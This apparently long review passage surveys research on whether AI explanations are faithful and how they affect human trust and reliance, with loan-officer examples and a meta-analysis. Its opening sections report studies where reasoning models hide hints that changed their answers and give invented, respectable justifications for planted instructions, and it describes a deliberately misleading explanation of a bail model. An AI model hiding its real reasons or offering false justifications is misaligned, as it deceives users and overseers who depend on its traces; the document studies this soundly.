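In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises these results and repeats the test with 12 models whose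 weights are publicly available.

Young first asked each model 498 questions without hints, then again with a hint towards a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, for example, B. Another was that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If the model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced, and a second AI judged whether the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint. The trace did so in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

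In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. When a different automated procedure was applied to the same traces, the average for all models was 82.6% instead of 69.7%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that researchers can only assess faithfulness indirectly, and that their conclusions can change with the model, the task and the test. A single percentage means little, but in both studies every model left out some of the hints that had changed its answers.

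Models acknowledged some types of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged the hint about unauthorised access in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in 35.5%. An officer might most want to know when social pressure has influenced the AI, for example through a note in the file showing that the branch manager favours rejection.

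Young also searched the traces and final answers for keywords, and found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, since a trace can mention a professor without relying on the professor's opinion. Still, the gap is large, so an officer who reads only the answer could see an argument about missed payments when the trace also discussed the manager's note.

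Hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions that contained no hints. One sign is that a model contradicts itself, for example by agreeing both that one river is longer than another and that it is shorter, and argues differently each time. Reasoning models, which are trained to write a trace before they answer, did better but were still not entirely faithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) instead identifies which concepts in a question most affect the model's answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions them.

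### Planting a thought in the trace

A reasoning trace could be unfaithful because it has no effect on the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting sentences into the traces of three models. They used 50 requests for lists, each with one item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

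The planted sentence told the model to leave that item out and gave a reason. In the extreme version, the reason for leaving out Einstein was that he was human and the writer hated humans. In the plausible version, it was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The model then continued from the planted sentence as if it had written it. There were 45,000 runs in total, with 100 per request for each model and one condition without a planted sentence. Afterwards, Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had not mentioned the item.

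| Model | Item listed, nothing planted | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted sentences changed most of the lists, so the traces affected the answers. But when asked, the models rarely gave the extreme reason and instead offered respectable ones, such as wanting a diversity of scientific fields. Hao and colleagues knew what had changed the lists, so they could tell that these later explanations were only justifications.

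The figures for plausible reasons are less certain. Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question only when the item was missing, yet they count follow-ups for all 30,000 runs with a planted sentence, including many where the item was still on the list. If their rates include those runs, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed the plausible reason in up to about 63% of the cases where it left the item out, instead of 35.3%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%. All their rates are also minimums, because they counted an answer as disclosure only if it both repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

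The models did not write the planted thoughts themselves, so the experiment cannot show how often models hide reasons that arise in ordinary use. Listing famous people and brands is also very different from making loan decisions, and all three models date from 2025. But the results show that a trace and a later explanation are separate pieces of evidence. A user who asks a chatbot "Why did you say that?" gets newly written text, which may leave out what the trace contained.

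*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared several language models and found that those with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones. Larger models tended to write better explanations. The sample was small, and another AI rated the plausibility. Even if the correlation between models were strong, a user could not use it to tell whether a particular explanation is faithful.

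### Can users tell the difference?

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues approached people at a library copy machine and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which applies to everyone at a copy machine. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports that 60% agreed to a small request without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one. The empty reason worked this well only when the request was small, so people may pay more attention when more is at stake.

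Eiband and colleagues ran a similar test with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group of ten saw no explanations. Another saw real ones, which described how the algorithm used her data and how certain it was. A third saw placebo explanations, such as a statement that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

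The groups with real and placebo explanations gave similar ratings for trust and for how well they understood the algorithm, mostly higher than the group without explanations. Four people in each of these two groups chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did. With ten people per group, this difference could easily be chance. The placebo also had some content, a promise that users would get the best result from the recommendation. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

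Lakkaraju and Bastani tested explanations designed to mislead. They surveyed 47 law students about what an AI should consider when advising judges on bail. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and most wanted it to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They also produced three explanations of the model, which matched its predictions 97% to 99% of the time.

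Forty-one of the students each saw either the model itself or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted features | 88% |

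Although the groups had only about ten people each, the differences between them were very large. The students were misled even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. They knew something about bail decisions and judged the explanation sensibly by their own standards, but they had no way to find out that it described a different model. When six other students could ask for explanations of how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, only one trusted the model.

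People may notice a false explanation more easily when they can compare it with another. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) showed 99 people headlines that language models had suggested for news articles, with various kinds of explanation. For some headlines, the researchers had instructed the model to give a false account of its reasoning. When participants rated responses one at a time, which is how most people see them in everyday use, they trusted those with false explanations about as much as the others. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed those with false explanations lower. The researchers did not verify that the other explanations were faithful, so some of those may also have been false.

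Unfaithful explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it came with none. Participants tended to go with their own intuition. Many people have opinions about pop songs, so participants may have found it easy to disagree with the AI's reasons.

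A faithful explanation can lead people to underrate an AI if it looks strange to them. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them. An AI may be accurate because it uses patterns that no person would think of. A company that wanted users to trust such an AI would have a reason to replace its faithful explanations with more familiar ones.

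### An unfaithful argument can still be useful

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an AI that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Yet users would soon make better decisions, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg use the example to argue that better decisions are no evidence that an explanation is faithful. The example also implies that an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful.

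A more realistic case is an argument that the user can check. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the AI found it. The loan officer who reads that the applicant has few savings can check the applicant's bank statements. If they show a year's salary saved, the argument fails and the officer has reason to reconsider the recommendation. Claims are often harder to check than this one.

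Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to rate 20 statements as true or false before and after seeing an AI's verdict. A wrong verdict changed beliefs more with a deceptive explanation than with no explanation, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. But participants found explanations less credible when the reasons did not logically support the verdict. People can check an argument's logic from the text alone, but a logically valid argument that starts from an invented fact is harder to catch.

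Checking an argument shows only whether the answer is well supported. An officer who confirms that the applicant has few savings may be right to reject her, but still not know whether the AI discriminates or how it will treat the next applicant. To learn that, the officer needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that shows how the AI decided.

### Testing whether users understand the AI

If ratings cannot distinguish faithful explanations from justifications, researchers can test what people can do after reading them. One such test is the prediction task on Hoffman and colleagues' list. In a version called forward simulation, people predict the output from the input and the explanation. In two related tasks that Lakkaraju and Bastani list from earlier work, people check whether an output fits the explanation or work out how the output would change if the input changed.

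People can score well on a prediction test without understanding the AI. If an AI accepts 90% of applicants, someone who always predicts acceptance will be right 90% of the time. The explanation may also give away the answer, since anyone who reads that the missed payments "outweigh the good income" can predict a rejection. Researchers can avoid this by giving explanations during practice and removing them for the test.

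In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age to claim US retirement benefits in ten practice scenarios and ten test scenarios. After each practice scenario, everyone saw the correct age. One group also read an informative explanation, another read a placebo explanation that contained nothing new, and a third got no explanation. People rated the informative and placebo explanations as equally satisfying, but those who had read the informative ones made smaller errors in the test than those who had read placebos. They also earned larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups, although their advantage in error size over the group without explanations was not quite significant (p = .07).

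Even a test that hid the explanations would not expose the misleading explanation of the bail model. Someone who had memorised it could predict the model's output in about 98% of ordinary cases and still be wrong about which features the model used. The test needs cases that change one correlated feature and keep the others the same, such as two defendants who differ only in race. A person who believed the misleading explanation would predict the same output for both, even if the model's outputs differed.

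Predicting the AI's errors is harder than predicting its outputs, and more useful for deciding when to rely on it. An officer may know that the AI usually rejects people who have recently changed jobs without knowing that many of those rejections are mistaken. Researchers can test for this knowledge by showing officers new applications with the AI's recommendations and asking which are wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and an officer flags 15, of which 10 are real errors. The officer has judged 85 recommendations correctly, only five more than if they had flagged nothing, but has caught half the errors. The share of errors caught is therefore worth reporting separately. Shymanski and colleagues' experiment could not test this kind of understanding because the AI's answer was always the correct one.

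People's impressions are a poor substitute for such tests. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants rated their understanding lower after taking a test of it. They also cite Buçinca and colleagues, who argue that neither ratings nor tests of mental models reliably predict how well people decide with an AI's help, and that researchers should measure the decisions themselves.

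## Do explanations make people follow AI advice more often?

An explanation could make people follow an AI's advice more often whether or not it is correct, or it could help them follow more correct advice and less incorrect advice. To tell which happens, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice.

Early research on military automation suggested that explanations can make people rely on advice too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked people to look at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave its answer. Participants initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had learnt why the aid might err. Those who had learnt this trusted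 and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

Warning people about an aid's weaknesses can make them trust it more. Suppose people are told that the aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a person. Its past mistakes now look understandable, although the aid is no better than before. The warning helps a viewer catch the next mistake only if they can see that a shadow is causing it. Otherwise, it restores trust whether or not the aid is good.

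### When people and the AI are equally accurate

In much of the later research on AI explanations, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more often improved their decisions. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight such results, and in each the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together.

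Bansal's team wanted to know whether explanations help when people and the AI are about equally accurate. In pilot studies, they measured how accurate people were without the AI, then chose test items on which the AI did about as well.

| Task | Items per person | People alone (pilot) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 85% | 84% |
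| Law-school admission test, four options | 20 | 67% | 65% |

About 100 people completed each version of each task. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a feature attribution made with LIME, which highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. Some participants saw only the words that supported the recommended answer, while others also saw the words that supported the opposite answer, in a different colour.

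No automatic method could produce reasonable explanations for the law questions, so one of the researchers wrote them. The researcher shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of correct answers to at most two sentences each, and wrote similar arguments for the wrong answers. The explanations were therefore justifications, because the researcher had no part in the AI's choice of answer.

After each item, participants learnt whether they were right. On the reviews, they earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus if they got more than 90% right. Someone who accepted every recommendation would score 84% and miss the bonus.

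On the beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and the confidence percentage were right 89% of the time. People working alone were right 82% of the time in the main study, so this group achieved complementary performance. Those who also saw the supporting words highlighted were right 88% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .24). Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

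The small overall difference combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. The paper reports the split between right and wrong advice without significance tests. Everyone who did a given task saw the same items, so the results for wrong advice depend on only eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven law questions, and different items might have misled people more or less often.

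For book reviews, however, explanations of the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to be wary of the AI because most of its mistakes on book reviews were easy to see. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law questions. One participant wrote that they had tried taking the AI's advice for a few rounds and stopped after it led them to two wrong answers.

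The comments also suggest how highlights could mislead. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27% of those judging beer reviews and 32% of those judging book reviews used them to read faster. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and only the praise is highlighted, a hurried reader may miss the complaint. Highlighting both praise and complaints makes this less likely. In the pilot study, it reduced the harm from wrong advice but also made people less accurate overall than highlighting only one side.

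### Explanations that depend on the AI's confidence

Bansal and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both kinds of highlight in what they called adaptive explanations. These always highlighted the words that supported the AI's recommendation, and added the words against it when the AI was less confident. The threshold was the AI's median confidence, about 89%, so half of the 50 reviews fell on each side.

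With adaptive explanations, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as the researchers had hoped. But their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the confidence percentage.

The AI's record on these reviews helps explain why. Below the threshold, it was correct on 18 of 25 reviews, so people who disagreed with it more often would reject much correct advice unless they could judge the reviews well themselves. Above the threshold, it was correct on 24 of 25. To improve on the AI there, a person had to find its one high-confidence mistake, and the adaptive explanation for that review gave no reason for suspicion.

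One group saw explanations in which a researcher, rather than the AI, had chosen the highlighted phrases. On beer reviews, 53% of this group rated the explanations as useful, compared with 38% of those who saw the AI's adaptive explanations, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .19).

The comparison group in this experiment saw the AI's confidence as a percentage, which they could use to judge individual recommendations. Some participants reported accepting the AI's answer only if its confidence was above a certain level, usually between 80% and 100%. The experiment therefore tested what explanations add to a confidence percentage, which is a harder test than comparing them with a recommendation alone.

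### How appropriate reliance can rise without better judgement

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues made the easier comparison, between participants who saw only the AI's verdicts on whether a price was reasonable and participants who also saw written reasons. The team preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Three car experts, who had not seen the AI's advice, had decided which prices were too high.

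The written reasons raised the rate of following right advice by almost five percentage points, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = .007). The small drop in overriding wrong advice could easily be chance (p = .515), but the reasons may still have had an effect there. The study had only a third as many decisions with wrong advice as with right advice, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 31% fall in the odds of overriding wrong advice to a 20% rise.

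Half of the participants in each of these groups also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. The other half saw a single verdict, as users of most AI systems do. Among participants who saw a single verdict, written reasons raised how often they followed right advice from about 68% to 72%, and how often they followed wrong advice from about 56% to 60%. The experiment was too small to establish differences of this size, but the two increases are nearly equal, as one would expect if the reasons simply made people more willing to agree with the AI.

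Mishra and colleagues nevertheless report that explanations significantly increased appropriate reliance (p = .025, in a one-sided test for an increase). They measured appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that were correct. Since the AI was right in 75% of cases, that share could rise without people getting better at recognising its mistakes.

Participants who received both written reasons and separate verdicts show this even more clearly. They had the highest score for appropriate reliance, 66.9%, compared with 61.8% for those who received neither. But they also caught the fewest mistakes, overriding 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 43.8% for those who received neither. Mishra and colleagues point out that people would produce almost the same changes by agreeing with the AI more often, whether its advice was right or wrong.

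Other researchers define "appropriate reliance" differently. Raees and Papangelis describe three main ways of classifying reliance and found little research on which of them is valid. The broadest counts every correct final decision as appropriate reliance, including those where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "correct AI reliance" in a narrower scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. A finding that explanations increased appropriate reliance therefore may not mean that people used better judgement, depending on how the researchers defined the term.

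### Giving up a first answer

In both of these experiments, people saw the advice before they gave their own answer. Schemmer and colleagues instead used the sequential design, asking 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with the AI's advice. Half also saw LIME highlights showing which words had counted towards each answer. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose eight reviews it got right and eight it got wrong.

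When participants started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, those without highlights switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time, compared with 38.9% for those with highlights (p = .05). When participants started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, 71.9% of those without highlights and 69.5% of those with highlights kept their answer (p = .54).

With highlights, people's switches to right advice rose by 9.3 percentage points, and they gave up slightly more of their own right answers, by 2.4 points. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlights did more than make people rely on the AI more often, since that alone would also have made people give up significantly more of their right answers. But the lack of a significant increase is not enough to support this conclusion. A rough calculation from the reported test results suggests that the gap between the two changes could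 itself be due to chance. The data fit either better judgement or a general increase in willingness to switch.

The effect on accuracy is also uncertain. After seeing the advice, participants with highlights became 2.5 points more accurate, while those without became 1.6 points less accurate, a significant difference (p = .02). Part of the difference arose because the group with highlights had less accurate first answers (53.9% correct, against 55.5%). Final accuracy was 56.3% with highlights and 53.9% without, which was not a significant difference.

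Schemmer and colleagues suggest that explanations may work by teaching people about the task, so that participants learn from the AI more than they judge its advice. Someone who doesn't know what a fake hotel review looks like could learn from the highlighted words which phrases are common in fake reviews. People were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had much to learn and knew little that would help them catch the AI's mistakes.

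The highlights had no effect on reported trust, which averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale without them and 4.40 with them, even though people followed more right advice with them. Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to right advice, but also more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation between using explanations and trust scores (r = .26), which could arise because trusting people pay more attention to explanations. Schemmer and colleagues assigned explanations at random, so their result is better evidence about how highlighted words affect trust.

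### Showing people the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people follow a model's advice more when they can see exactly how it works. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up amounts for either two or eight of an apartment's features. Some participants saw the model's formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions.

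Everyone saw the same apartments, and on the ordinary ones all the versions of the model gave the same predictions and differed only in how they were presented. The explanation was global, and it was faithful because participants could see the actual calculation.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had learnt how it worked. Yet their estimates were no closer to its predictions than those of people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula (p = .5). Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, since the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. They also reported more confidence in the model, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, prices were a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country. There was again no difference in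 how closely people followed the model, and the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

Seeing the eight-feature formula seems to have made people follow the model less. In the first two experiments, participants who saw it strayed further from the model's predictions than the other groups did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. They suggest that participants may have thought the formula was wrong to subtract money for each additional room, which it did to allow for the overlap between rooms and bedrooms.

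The formula had the opposite effect when the model made a large error. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, although few buyers would pay that much for two extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not (p = .003 in the first experiment and p < .001 in the second). They could have worked out the problem from the formula, but most seem not to have noticed anything odd.

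In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before being introduced to the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction. Someone who first guesses $800,000, learns that the model predicts $1 million, and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway. People who saw the two-feature formula moved no further than those who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. This time, seeing the formula did not make people worse at correcting the overpriced apartment, perhaps because they had already looked at it closely on their own.

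The fourth experiment tested whether people had overlooked the unusual apartments while reading the formula. Without a warning, participants who saw the formula corrected the model less than those who didn't, as before. When participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The formula is therefore harmful mainly when it draws attention away from the case. A loan officer checking how many points the AI took off for each item may similarly miss that the applicant's income is ten times higher than the job could plausibly pay.

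While preparing the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that explanations can influence people before any advice appears. In a pilot version, participants estimated one apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. Those who saw the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had begun to use the model's price per bathroom. Experiments that alternate estimates and predictions in this way, including the one with hotel reviews, may therefore count part of an explanation's influence as the person's own opinion.

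### The kind of explanation and the kind of task

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied one kind of explanation on one task, while Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four kinds on two tasks. In one task, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

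In Wang and Yin's study, each participant made 32 predictions, answering before and after seeing the AI's advice. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation or one of four kinds: the general importance of each feature to the model, each feature's contribution to the particular prediction, similar past cases, or a counterfactual. Wang and Yin found that the effects differed greatly between the two tasks, which they attribute to people's knowledge of the subject. In a review, Schemmer and colleagues summarise Wang and Yin's results for appropriate reliance as positive for feature contributions and as showing no effect for the other three kinds.

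People who are familiar with a task can still rely too much on AI advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reviews research on appropriate reliance and calls the effects of explanations inconclusive. It cites an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations led people who said they were familiar with the task to accept the AI's advice too readily. People who feel familiar with a subject may not know enough to spot the AI's errors, and an explanation in familiar terms may look right to them.

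A small lending experiment suggests that explanations that predict a decision's consequences may be especially persuasive. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications (*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2022). The AI was right about eight of them. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, another also saw how important each feature was to the model in general, and a third also saw how much money the AI expected the lender to gain or lose from each decision.

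Without an explanation, people followed 62.0% of the wrong advice. They followed 62.5% when shown feature importance and 70.9% when shown predicted gains and losses. The group shown gains and losses also followed somewhat more of the right advice, and overall accuracy was about 66% in all three groups. The increase seems to have come mostly from predicted losses. When the AI forecast that a loan would lose money, people followed its advice 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the same applications without an explanation. People tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so a loan officer who reads that an applicant would cost the bank $900 may not consider the rest of the application.

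Jakubik and colleagues call this a pilot study, and neither the rise in following wrong advice (p = .14) nor the difference for predicted losses (p = .08) was significant. Schemmer and colleagues' review still lists predicted outcomes as having a negative effect on appropriate reliance. A tally of positive and negative effects gives a pilot study the same weight as an experiment with hundreds of people, so readers of such summaries should check the size and certainty of each result.

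### How large and how general is the effect?

Several of these experiments measured how often people followed right and wrong advice, with and without explanations. So did a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, which gave people an AI's verdicts along with evidence documents. In the table, the figures for Schemmer and colleagues are much lower than the others because they cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

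| Experiment | Explanation | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Written reasons | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Highlighted words | 29.6% → 38.9% | 28.1% → 30.6% |
| Warren and colleagues | Reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |
| Jakubik and colleagues | Importance of features | about 80% → 82% | 62.0% → 62.5% |
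| Jakubik and colleagues | Predicted gains and losses | about 80% → 84% | 62.0% → 70.9% |

All ten figures for how often people followed the advice were higher with explanations, by about 2 to 9 percentage points for right advice and 0.5 to 9 points for wrong advice. Only two of the increases were statistically significant, both for right advice: the one in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues and, barely, the one in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. The consistent direction is some evidence for a small general effect, though these few experiments are not a systematic sample of the research.

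The increase was larger for right advice in three rows and for wrong advice in the other two. If explanations generally helped people tell good advice from bad, people should have followed wrong advice less often, but this did not happen in any row. Whether a few extra points of reliance improve decisions therefore depends mostly on how often the AI is right.

Suppose a loan officer handles 100 applications, and the AI is right about 80 of them. If explanations made the officer four percentage points more likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong, the officer would accept about three more right recommendations and one more wrong one. The officer would probably not notice the change. A bank that handles a million applications would accept about 32,000 more right recommendations and 8,000 more wrong ones.

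The content of an explanation may affect reliance less than one would hope. Jakubik and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which examples and feature-based explanations made people follow an AI more often, even when the content was random. They also cite van der Waa and colleagues, who found that rules and examples increased reliance on both right and wrong advice. One proposed reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, so they examine its advice less carefully.

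But explanations can also give people reasons to reject advice, and some reduce reliance. Unfaithful explanations did so in the Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues. The eight-feature apartment formula also made people follow the model less closely, even though it was faithful.

Most participants were online workers who made a few dozen decisions at most, for small payments, about subjects such as hotel reviews and used cars. People with more at stake might read explanations more carefully, or might be more anxious for a reason to agree with the AI. The experiments also gave people little time to learn when the AI was unreliable. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each item whether they had been right, and those who judged book reviews seem to have become more sceptical as a result. Mishra and colleagues gave no such feedback, and Schemmer and colleagues gave it only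 on two practice reviews. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have.

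## Do explanations make decisions better?

A few extra points of reliance change accuracy so little that a single experiment usually won't detect the difference. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects because it pools many experiments. Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In these studies, some participants received AI advice with explanations, and others received AI advice alone or no help. Every decision was either right or wrong, and Haag compared the share each group got right.

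The studies used different tasks, so Haag converted each result into a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical participant's score lies from the average.

| Explained AI advice compared with | Participants | Pooled SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
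| AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.52 would mean a gain of about five points, and an SMD of 0.09 a gain of about one. Officers who already had the AI's recommendations would get about one more application right in every 100 if they also saw explanations, with an interval of 0.1 to 1.6.

Suppose we pick one person at random from each group. If scores follow a bell curve, these effect sizes mean that the person with explained advice would outscore the person without help about 64% of the time, but would outscore the person with unexplained advice only about 52.5% of the time. If explanations made no difference, the second figure would be 50%.

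The larger effect comes mostly from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* by giving one group no AI, another the AI's predictions, and a third the predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to improve decisions, but the explanations added no benefit of their own.

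An effect as small as 0.09 also helps explain why single experiments disagree. A researcher would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Bansal and colleagues, for example, had about 100. Most experiments of that size will find nothing, and a few will find sizeable gains or losses by chance. A small average effect can also hide changes that cancel out. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance, mostly on wrong predictions, but accuracy hardly changed.

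The conversion into loan decisions is only a rough guide, because an SMD depends partly on how many cases each participant judged. If every participant has a 70% chance of judging each case correctly, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points over ten cases and about 5 over a hundred. A one-point gain in accuracy would then be an SMD of 0.07 with ten cases and 0.22 with a hundred.

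### How solid is the small gain?

Haag rated every study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers problems such as unclear randomisation, dropping participants after the experiment starts, and reporting only some results. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns, and four had a high risk. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits from adding explanations to AI advice.

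| Risk of bias | SMD over AI advice alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The differences between the three groups were significant (p = .02), but the low-risk studies did not show a significant effect on their own. For the middle group, Haag reports a p-value of .02 and an interval that includes zero, which cannot both be right. The low-risk label is also fairly generous, because Haag gave it to studies whose only problem was that they had not published a plan in advance.

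Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15, p = .06). When Haag removed the five of the 68 comparisons that differed most from the rest, the effect was 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.16), and the remaining results were much more consistent. Whether the effect is significant therefore depends on which studies are left out, but its size changes little. All these estimates lie between 0.05 and 0.10, which for the loan officers means between half an application and one application in every 100.

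Explained advice had a larger advantage over no help in studies with a low risk of bias (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37), so the advantage does not depend on weak studies.

Haag also compared types of explanation, again with AI advice alone as the baseline. Feature attributions had an SMD of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), examples 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27), and counterfactuals −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the SMD for feature attributions differed significantly from zero. However, the three types did not differ significantly from one another (p = .49), and the wide intervals for examples and counterfactuals both include 0.11, so these results don't show that feature attribution is the best type.

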